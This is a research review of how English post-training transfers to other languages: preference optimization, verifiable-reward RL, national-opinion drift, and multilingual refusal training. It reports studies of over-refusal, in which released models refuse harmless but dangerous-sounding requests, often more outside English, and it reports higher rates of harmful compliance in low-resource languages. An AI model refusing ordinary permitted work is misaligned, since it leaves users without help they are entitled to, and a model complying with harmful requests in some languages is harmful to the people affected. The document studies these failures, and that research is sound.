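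In the non-English preference pairs, one response was a machine translation of an English answer, and the reward model rejected the translation 91% of the time. DPO on these pairs therefore trains the model to avoid translationese, which the English pairs could not do. This can't explain RLOO's improvement, however, because RLOO used only the prompts, and the model generated its own responses.

### Preference pairs from the model's own responses

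RLOO may have transferred better than DPO because it was online, or simply because Aya learned from its own responses instead of those of other models. For *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues separated the two by building DPO pairs from the model's own responses before training began. They took 20,000 English prompts and translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one. The rejected one was the response whose score was closest to

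μ − 2σ,

where μ is the mean of the 64 scores and σ their standard deviation. If the mean were 4 and the standard deviation 1.5, the rejected response would be the one nearest to 1. Earlier work in English had found that this gives better results than always rejecting the worst response.

The table shows how many points EuroLLM 9B's score on structured tests, such as reading comprehension, changed after training on English or on the test language. The instruction-tuning columns show the results of ordinary training on the dataset's own responses or on translations of them.

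| Test language | DPO, English | DPO, test language | Instruction tuning, English | Instruction tuning, test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −5.3 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −2.9 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 | −1.6 | −3.9 |

DPO with preference pairs in the test language did better than DPO with English pairs in four of the six languages, but its higher average comes entirely from Italian. Without Italian, the average gain was 0.6 points with English pairs and 0.3 with pairs in the test language. On these tests, the choice between them made little difference.

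Instruction tuning mostly lowered the scores, and translated data lowered them more. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation errors matter less in DPO because they affect both responses to a prompt, whereas instruction tuning trains the model to copy flawed text. But the DPO responses were also the model's own, which probably explains part of the difference between the two methods, since instruction tuning on the model's own best responses lowered scores much less than tuning on the translated ones.

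Other results also suggest that it matters whether a model trains on its own responses. Training EuroLLM with DPO on a smaller model's responses produced smaller gains and sometimes lowered the score. In a small test on Danish tasks, online DPO, which generates new responses during training, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, while offline DPO gained about 0.6. The test covered one language with only 16 responses per prompt, so it is weak evidence against the RLOO result. But it suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit by letting the model write its own responses once, which is simpler than online training.

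In a multilingual version, the two responses in a pair could be in different languages. Training worked best when the prompt was in the language of the preferred response, and other arrangements lowered the French score by up to 4.7 points. After this training, EuroLLM wrote better open-ended answers in all seven languages, winning 54% to 58% of comparisons against the original model when one LLM judged them and 51% to 57% when another did. It gained at most half a point on structured tests in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data.

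### Rewards that a program can check

All these methods depend on a reward model, which can be wrong or exploited. For problems with a definite answer, a developer can instead use a program that extracts the final answer, compares it with the correct one, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The correct answer to a math problem is the same in Swahili as in English, so the grading doesn't get less accurate in low-resource languages. This method only works for tasks such as math, logic and programming, and it doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear or polite.

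Developers often combine such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G.

Here G is the number of attempts, rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is the resulting training signal. The original version also divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

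*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with instruction tuning on translated math problems, using the 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5. The table shows percent accuracy on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in ten languages.

| Training | English | Average of the other nine | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 28.3 | 7.3 |
| Instruction tuning on English | 64.7 | 43.0 | 6.9 |
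| GRPO on English | 85.8 | 60.1 | 9.5 |
| GRPO on Chinese | 86.1 | 63.8 | 10.3 |
| GRPO on German | 91.0 | 69.4 | 15.9 |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO beat instruction tuning by 21 points in English and by 17 in the other languages. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning generalizes better across languages, but the instruction data hardly helped in English either, so GRPO was more effective overall rather than especially good at transfer. On harder problems, English instruction tuning matched or beat GRPO in French, German and Spanish but did far worse in Chinese and Japanese.

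Performance in Swahili barely improved with any training, probably because the model's comprehension of Swahili was too poor. More surprisingly, training on German problems helped more than training on English ones, even on English problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on languages other than English leads the model to reason in a language different from the prompt's, which may help it generalize, but they call this analysis preliminary.

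### Nine models and eleven training languages

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale in *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of 11 languages and once on all of them together. Each run had 500 steps of 64 problems, with eight attempts per problem. The problems came from a program that generates mazes, arithmetic problems, logic problems and other puzzles in 14 languages, and makes them harder as the model improves. Adjusting the difficulty this way avoids a weakness of translated datasets, where a problem of suitable difficulty in English may be too hard in Telugu.

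The table shows the average improvement over the starting models in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 |
| Spanish | 22.7 | 27.5 |
| Japanese | 21.5 | 26.8 |
| Thai | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| Russian | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 |
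| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 |

English training achieved about three quarters or more of the possible gain in most languages, but only 61% in Telugu and 54% in Swahili. These averages include base models with no earlier post-training, which had the most room to improve. For the released Qwen3 4B, English training added 9.4 points in English and 6.8 in Swahili, while Swahili training added 22.0 in Swahili.

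When a language was missing from the training data, training on a language other than English often helped it more than training on English did. Korean and Italian, for example, were in none of the runs. Training on Russian or Japanese added 26.3 points in Korean, compared with 23.5 for English, and training on Spanish added 25.8 points in Italian, compared with 22.1 for English. German again transferred better than English, but by only about one point on average, far less than in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The choice of training language mattered even less on kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data, where Thai added an average of 9.1 points across the 14 languages, English 8.7 and Swahili 7.2.

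### The language of the reasoning

A program that checks only the final answer leaves the model free to reason in any language. To control this, Dobler and colleagues gave some models a bonus for correct attempts that reasoned in English, and others a bonus for correct attempts that reasoned in the language of the problem. The second bonus can only work if the model already sometimes reasons in that language, so the researchers applied it where at least 2.5% of the original model's reasoning was in the language.

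The bonuses mostly worked when models were tested in their training language. Models with the English bonus reasoned in English 91% of the time, and models with the other bonus reasoned in the training language 95% of the time. In languages they had not been trained on, models with the other bonus were less predictable, reasoning in the training language 51% of the time, in the user's language 35% and in English 9%. After training on all 11 languages, the model reasoned in the user's language even when it had not been trained on that language.

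For languages used in training, reasoning in English was slightly more accurate, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The advantage was small in French, Chinese, Japanese and German, and larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Earlier studies reported losses of 10 points or more from reasoning in the user's language, but with little or no training in those languages. The new figures are close to what Mofakhami and colleagues found with instruction tuning on most of their tests. Users who want to follow the reasoning may find a loss of this size acceptable.

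Some failures do not show in the average, however. The smallest Gemma 3 got much worse at easy math when trained to reason in Swahili, but improved when trained on Swahili problems with English reasoning. Gemma 3 4B had the same decline with Bengali but not with Swahili.

### Losses outside the training tasks

Training in one language can also damage abilities in others. Training Qwen3 4B in Swahili improved its performance on Swahili puzzles but lowered its score by 19.2 points on tasks involving English text, such as sorting English words, when the instructions were in English. When the instructions were in Swahili, its score on the same tasks rose by 6.6 points.

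Losses were more widespread on hard math problems. The released Qwen3 4B solved about 38% of them before this training. Its accuracy across 18 languages fell by 4.2 points after English training, 17.8 after Chinese training and 27.9 after Russian training. It still fell by 22.4 points when English was one of 11 training languages. The base version improved by 14 points on these problems, to 17.5%. Training on simple puzzles seems to have erased much of what the released model had learned in earlier post-training, and English prompts seem to have protected against this.

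This is a good reason to keep English data when further training a finished model, even if another language transfers slightly better on the training tasks. But the researchers ran each configuration only once, did not tune the settings for each model and language, and left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty might have reduced some of the losses.

### Dialects and unintended multilingual data

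The people who write and judge English training data have their own opinions and ways of speaking. If English preferences make a model more helpful in Arabic, they might also make its Arabic answers more American. Translating the data doesn't solve this, because translated preferences often carry over biases from the source language (*CAPO*, 2025).

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) looked for such effects by comparing models before and after post-training. The study tested four chat models built on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, both now superseded, along with their base models and most of the intermediate versions.

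In one test, models read transcripts of a game in which a player describes a secret word, and had to guess the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models guessed right 5% to 8% of the time and did about equally well in each dialect. Instruction tuning on one dataset raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players. A gap of about 1 point between dialects grew to as much as 17.1 points in the tuned models. Preference training afterward had a much smaller effect.

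Across nine languages, post-training mostly improved reading comprehension, and no model got significantly worse. At extracting answers from a passage, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six. The researchers attribute this difference to the instruction data. A language classifier found that 13.1% of Tülu's supposedly English data was in other languages, compared with about 0.1% of Zephyr's. The models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove the explanation, but it is consistent with the experiments in which a small share of data in other languages made a large difference. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's.

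### National opinions

Ryan and colleagues then gave the models 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They measured how closely each model's answer probabilities matched each country's responses, and compared the United States with the other countries. The Llama 2 base model was 0.3 points closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, and the chat version was 4.5 points closer. For China, the difference grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States, and the chat model was 3.5 points closer to the United States. The other chat models shifted in the same direction. There was no clear change relative to Germany, Brazil or Australia.

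The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Starling by having it score answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched how favorably Americans had rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll (rank correlation 0.93). But Starling did not adopt this ranking, and its own stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Few training prompts were probably about such matters, so the reward model's opinions on them had little effect on training. An assistant therefore may not share the opinions of the reward model used to train it.

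Newer work suggests that instruction tuning influences opinions more than preference training does. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. Instruction tuning on conversations with ChatGPT quickly raised one model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, while tuning on another dataset made the model more supportive. DPO on a standard preference dataset then moved no position by more than 13 points on the three topics reported, though a different preference method moved one by 27. The preferred and rejected responses in such datasets usually express nearly the same values, so they provide little training signal for changing the model's positions. Preference training on pairs built to differ clearly in values did change them.

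Current models still match the values of some countries better than others. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with survey data, using a scale of individualism. The advice was 1.85 points more individualist than people in Nigeria and 0.82 points more than people in India. In Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist than people there, which doesn't fit the idea that models apply American values everywhere. The paper suggests that the training text contains outdated stereotypes of Japan.

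It is also unclear how much of this comes from English post-training. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the familiar closeness to Western values in models from American, European and Chinese developers, including models meant for Chinese speakers. A model with Arabic post-training did not move toward Arab values. The paper attributes the pattern more to the usual test, ten survey questions in English, than to the training data. Post-training can also move models in opposite directions. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama and Qwen more likely to put a user's preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral less likely.

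### Shared standards of quality

The main reply to the objection is that people often prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to values. People everywhere want answers that are correct, relevant and complete, and training on English preferences can teach a model to give such answers without teaching it American opinions. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, point out that ratings and preferences can reflect how factual, helpful or fluent a response is, as well as whether the rater shares its values. Spanish raters' preference for summaries chosen by an English reward model also supports this reply.

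But this reply shows only that quality transfers, and opinions could transfer too. If a single preference can mix the two, a dataset can contain both. The tests that show gains in other languages are also poorly suited to detecting transferred opinions. Dang and colleagues used instructions chosen to avoid cultural and geographic references, and their judge was an American model. The opinion tests by Ryan and colleagues and by Bhatia and colleagues were in English, so they show only that post-training on mostly English data can change a model's answers to English speakers. To find out whether Arabic speakers get the same opinions, researchers would have to ask the questions in Arabic, before and after preference training on English alone.

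## Refusals learned mostly in English

In the 2023 system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and safety measures, OpenAI acknowledged that most of its alignment data was in English. It wrote that there was "some evidence" that the safety measures generalize to other languages, but that it had not tested this robustly.

Two years later, most developers still reported little about this. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 models with a system report, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and testing. Some other developers may have done this work without reporting it. The survey also concludes from earlier studies that refusal training does not transfer effectively between languages,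 whereas training against toxic text does. Experiments from 2026 show that refusals can transfer well between European languages, although the averages don't show some serious failures.

### Training refusals on English alone

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the most direct test in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They used DPO to restore refusals in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that had lost most of them. Each training example contained a harmful request, a preferred refusal and a rejected compliant answer. Language models wrote the requests directly in each of 12 European languages rather than translating an English set.

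The researchers trained each model on four mixtures:

- English only (2,889 pairs);
- six high-resource languages, namely English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese (17,334 pairs);
- all twelve languages, which adds Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian (34,668 pairs);
- all of them except English (31,779 pairs).

They then tested the models on 1,400 new harmful requests per language. Two safety classifiers labeled the responses, with GPT-4o-mini as the tiebreaker. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. "Lower-resource" means the six languages from Polish to Latvian, although Polish and Czech are fairly common on the web.

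| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training only in English eliminated most harmful answers in every language, but Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that it is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. After English-only training, that model still gave harmful answers to 5.1% of requests on average across the twelve languages, but to 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. After training on all twelve languages, the rates in Slovenian and Slovak were 1.5% and 0.7%. Because an average can hide such failures, Yong and colleagues recommend also reporting the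 result for the worst language.

The smaller model's results don't fit the conclusion. In the lower-resource languages, it gave fewer harmful answers after training on English than after training on all twelve languages. The English-trained version also did better on a separate test of toxic text, averaging 1.0% compared with 2.2% for the twelve-language version. Both were far below the starting model's 18.1%.

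### Training on one language at a time

The researchers also trained the smaller model on each language separately. Each run used 2,889 pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, and its last column gives the English-trained model's result in each row's language.

| Training language | In the training language | Average of the other 11 | English-trained model |
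|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 | – |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| German | 1.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Italian | 4.7 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 12.1 | 0.4 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 | 3.4 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

Training on English transferred best. In seven of the other 11 languages, it worked better than training on the language itself. Transfer also tended to be strong between related languages. The model trained on Spanish gave harmful answers to 1.9% of Portuguese requests but 23.8% of Latvian ones, though the English-trained model did better even in Portuguese.

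The English data may have been better, but this can't be the main reason English was the best source. In a manual check of 100 pairs per language, 93 of the rejected English responses were actually dangerous, compared with 57 in German and 63 in French. A pair teaches the model less about what to avoid if the rejected response is harmless, yet French and German were still the next-best sources after English.

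Some of English's advantage may come from language confusion. After English-only training, the smaller model answered in the user's language about half the time in the lower-resource languages, down from 84%. A refusal in English still counts as safe, and the model may refuse more reliably in English than in Slovak. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language, which might be why its failures were more visible.

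The other single-language runs give this explanation some support. The French-trained model answered Slovak requests in Slovak only 8% of the time, and 1.9% of its answers were harmful. The Italian-trained model answered in Slovak 79% of the time, and 25.3% of its answers were harmful. The Lithuanian-trained model is an exception, since it answered in Slovak only 5% of the time but 12.3% of its answers were still harmful.

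### Data size and leftover refusals

The four main mixtures differ in size as well as language. Every run made three passes through its data, so the twelve-language models were trained on twelve times as many examples as the English-only ones. The larger model may have done better on the twelve-language data because it was trained on more examples of refusals.

Results from the intermediate mixture suggest that the choice of languages mattered too. Moving from English to six high-resource languages increased the data sixfold and lowered the larger model's rate of harmful answers in the lower-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the lower-resource languages only doubled the data, but it lowered the rate to 0.8%. Still, some results are hard to explain. The larger model gave harmful answers to 8.3% of Polish requests when its training data included Polish and every other language except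 English, but to 2.1% when it was trained only on English. A cleaner test would divide 2,889 pairs among the twelve languages, about 240 each, and repeat every run several times.

The starting models also make the results harder to interpret. Before the new training, the 8B model already avoided giving harmful answers to 41% of requests, and the 70B model to 32%. In German, the 8B model did so 74% of the time. Some of these responses were probably evasive or confused, but others may have been refusals left over from the multilingual safety training Meta gave the original Llama models. A model can lose most of its refusals and still retain some of what it learned about harmful requests. English DPO may therefore have reactivated refusals that the models had once learned in several languages. If so, the experiment overstates how well English data would work on a model that had never learned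 to refuse in any language.

All the requests in the training data were harmful, so a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked for general damage with a multiple-choice exam, on which average scores changed by less than a point. They also gave the models 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had an LLM judge rate their performance from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the smaller model's average fell from 2.1 to 1.1 after English-only training and to 1.7 after training on all twelve languages. The English-trained model refused nearly all harmful requests in these languages but could hardly do ordinary tasks. The scores don't show whether it refused the tasks, answered in the wrong language or wrote badly.

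### Refusal rates in released models

Testing released models shows how refusals transfer after a developer's full training process, but usually not how much of the refusal data was in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran their test on several open models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the languages in each group.

| Model | English | Five other high-resource languages | Six lower-resource languages |
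|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.4 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7 | 5.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 37.6 | 22.1 | 35.3 |

The larger Qwen2.5 was about as safe in the lower-resource languages as in English, but the smaller one was much less safe. The gap was even wider for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave harmful answers to less than 1% of English requests and 35% of Latvian ones. The safest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, almost always replied with the same short refusal in English. It answered German requests in German only 1% of the time, so a German speaker who knows no English would rarely get a harmful answer but usually couldn't read the refusal.

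These languages are all European, and results for one of the safest models in the table look very different in other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful requests in English and four other languages.

| Language | Native speakers | Requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
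| Yoruba | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

The number of people who speak a language doesn't determine how safely a model responds in it. Belarusian has far fewer speakers than Yoruba, but it is closely related to Russian, which probably helps the model understand it. In languages that a model covers well, refusal appears to depend on a shared internal feature.

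The rates in the table somewhat overstate the danger. Ivanova counted every response that was not a refusal as compliance, so even a confused or useless answer in Bashkir would count. In Belarusian, the model did not refuse about a quarter of the requests, but only 16% of its answers met the study's criterion for a successful harmful response.

Newer models' results in English are still a poor guide to their results in other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested models on 200 harmful requests in English and on variants of them in 59 other languages.

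| Model | Harmful answers, English originals | Harmful answers, translated variants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |

Olmo refused every harmful request in English but answered about one in seven in other languages. This is consistent with its refusals transferring poorly, since the published safety recipe for the Olmo 3 family relies on English data. Llama 3.3, however, did worse in English than in other languages. On a second test, with 500 English originals, Olmo and Apertus 70B again did much worse in translation, answering 10.7% and 14.2% of harmful requests, compared with about 3% in English.

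Small differences between English and other languages are less trustworthy. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models regrade some of the answers from Apertus 8B. Apertus was safer in English according to one model's grades, as it had been in the original grading, but less safe in English according to the other's. A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that a model can't write a coherent answer. An earlier, smaller Olmo 3 model gave harmful answers to only 4% of requests in Welsh and 6% in Amharic, compared with 39% in Korean, which it probably writes much better.

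### Refusing harmless requests

Models also fail users when they refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. This over-refusal could be worse in languages where the model is less able to tell such a question from a real threat.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four released models with versions that had lost most of their refusals. The paper defined the safety gain as how much less often the released model gave harmful answers than its counterpart. For Gemma 3, the gain was 78 percentage points in English and between 76 and 79 in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For Qwen2.5, it was 59 points in English and 57 to 61 in the other languages. By this measure, safety training protected speakers of all six languages about equally.

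To measure how much safety reduces helpfulness, the researchers gave both versions harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The next table shows the win rate of the version with few refusals, in percent, averaged over three sets of 100 prompts per language. The last column compares only pairs of answers of similar length, because the judge might prefer longer ones.

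| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference with answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +8.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +13.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 57.4 | 47.1 | −5.9 |

In Yoon and colleagues' results, safety training has a greater downside outside English for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama 3.3 shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that the downside is consistently greater for people who use other languages. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's downside is smaller outside English because its safety training failed to take effect there, but the training mostly worked, since its safety gain was 65 to 72 points in other languages, compared with 72 in English.

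The costs are more useful for comparing languages than for measuring how much helpfulness safety training takes away. For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 they are all well below 50%, which means that the judge usually found the released model more helpful in every language. One reason may be that removing the refusals damaged the other version. On a set of ordinary multilingual tests, the released Gemma 3 averaged 66.0 and the version without refusals averaged 62.2.

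To check whether this damage caused the gap between languages, the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that don't sound dangerous. The gap fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to about zero for Qwen2.5, so most of it seems to be specific to prompts that sound dangerous.

Outright refusals show a similar pattern. The next table gives the percentage of prompts in the hardest of the three sets that the released models refused. The researchers also translated this set into French and Ukrainian.

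| Model | English | Average of seven other languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 16 | Thai, 7 | French, 33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 26 | Thai, 16 | Ukrainian, 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 44 | Korean, 33 | Vietnamese, 53 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 17 | 14 | Korean and Ukrainian, 9 | Chinese, 22 |

Gemma 3 refused twice as often outside English, including in French, for which it had plenty of training data. Refusals were much rarer in the two easier sets, where differences in performance came mostly from how complete and usable the answers were. However, not every refusal in the hardest set was a mistake. One prompt was a question about how people made homemade explosives in past conflicts, and a judge model that Neuwinger and colleagues used classified about 20% of the prompts in a related set as harmful.

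### Over-refusal after English-only safety training

Yoon and colleagues also ran a small training experiment that avoids the problem of leftover refusals, because it started from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They tuned two copies on the same 60,000 instructions, divided equally among six languages. They also trained one copy on 20,000 English safety examples, which included both refusals and cases where the model should comply, and the other on 20,000 more ordinary instructions in the six languages.

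On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the judge preferred the copy without safety training in 57.9% of English comparisons. The average across Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai was only 41.6%. So the English safety data made the model less helpful in English without having the same effect elsewhere. The additional multilingual instructions can't explain this, because they should have helped the copy without safety training most in the other languages. The researchers left out Korean because both copies often wrote it incoherently.

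This could mean the model learned to be cautious mainly in English. But the comparison used only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether refusals of harmful requests also failed to transfer. It also covers only one model family, and the released Qwen3 was the only one of the four models with a clearly smaller penalty outside English.

### Refusal data in 44 languages

Developers can also train refusals in many languages and test whether they carry over to others. Neuwinger and colleagues turned English prompts into templates, translated them into 43 other languages, and filled in the blanks with either harmful or harmless content. Each harmful request has harmless counterparts with similar wording, so the model can't learn to refuse based on phrasing alone. They tuned several models on this data mixed with general instructions, then applied DPO to the models' own responses.

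The test covered 16 languages that were missing from the safety data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after both stages of training.

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

Apertus and Llama improved almost as much in the held-out languages as in the trained ones. Many held-out languages have a close relative in the training data, such as Croatian for Bosnian and Spanish for Catalan. Apertus improved much less in Zulu, from 12.4% to 9.7%, and in Hausa, from 11.1% to 6.9%. The experiment didn't include a version trained only on the English part of the data, so it doesn't show how much the other 43 languages contributed.

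The harmless counterparts made it possible to measure over-refusal on similar prompts. The next table shows how it changed at each stage.

| Model and stage | Harmful answers, other languages (%) | Harmless requests refused, English (%) | Harmless requests refused, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, released | 10.3 | 20.8 | 10.3 |
| After instruction tuning | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
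| After DPO | 1.4 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, released | 21.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| After instruction tuning | 4.3 | 10.3 | 28.4 |
| After DPO | 2.9 | 10.1 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, released | 15.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| After instruction tuning | 1.7 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| After DPO | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

As released, all three models refused harmless requests more often in English than in other languages, the opposite of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. This is possibly because refusals can transfer badly in two ways. Olmo seems to have rarely refused any request outside English, harmful or harmless. Gemma 3 refused harmful requests about equally often in every language but was worse at recognizing harmless ones outside English. Olmo would therefore look better than it is in a test of only harmless requests, and a test of only harmful ones would miss Gemma 3's problem.

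Instruction tuning on the new data made all three models refuse more harmless requests outside English. DPO then reversed most of the increase for Llama and all of it for Apertus, but Olmo still refused about one in five of these requests. The true rates are probably lower, because safety experts who reviewed some of the prompts agreed that they were harmless only 65% of the time. The training also reduced other skills. For instance, Llama's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

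## Explanations for the transfer

Leike asked why InstructGPT would follow instructions in French after being trained to follow them in English. Researchers and online commenters have offered four explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representations | The middle layers represent meaning largely apart from language, so training that changes them affects every language | Disabling the shared parts should change behavior in many languages at once |
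| Elicitation | Pretraining taught the skill in each language, and tuning only brings it out | Transfer should follow the amount of each language in pretraining |
| Simplicity | "Follow instructions" is a simpler rule than "follow instructions in English" | Transfer should reach every language the model understands |
| Stray data | Supposedly English data contains enough of other languages to teach the behavior | Transfer should disappear when the data is clean |

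### Shared representations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a hidden state h for every token. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by a matrix U, which gives a score z for each token t in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

z = Uh,  P(t) = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s),

where the sum runs over all tokens s. Hidden states have the same size in every layer, so researchers can apply this last step early and see which word an intermediate state is closest to. This method is called the logit lens.

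Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2. In one task, the prompt showed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur". They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could track the probabilities of "flower" and its Chinese equivalent from layer to layer.

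In the 70-billion-parameter model, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 of the 80 layers. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The smaller versions showed the same pattern, as did tests in German, French and Russian.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts, rather than translating everything into English first. They infer this because the logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that points toward vocabulary tokens, and this part was small in the middle layers. They suggest that the concepts lie closer to English words than to others because most of the training text was English. Their tasks had one-word answers, and they did not study what tuning changes.

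Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes similar results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model since superseded. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and looked for features, which are internal patterns of activity that they could link to a concept. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

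The researchers also changed the model's computation directly, suppressing the features for opposites and substituting synonym features they had found with an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the language of each question. English tuning would similarly have to change French and Chinese answers using only English material. However, the substituted features had to be about six times as strong as normal, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

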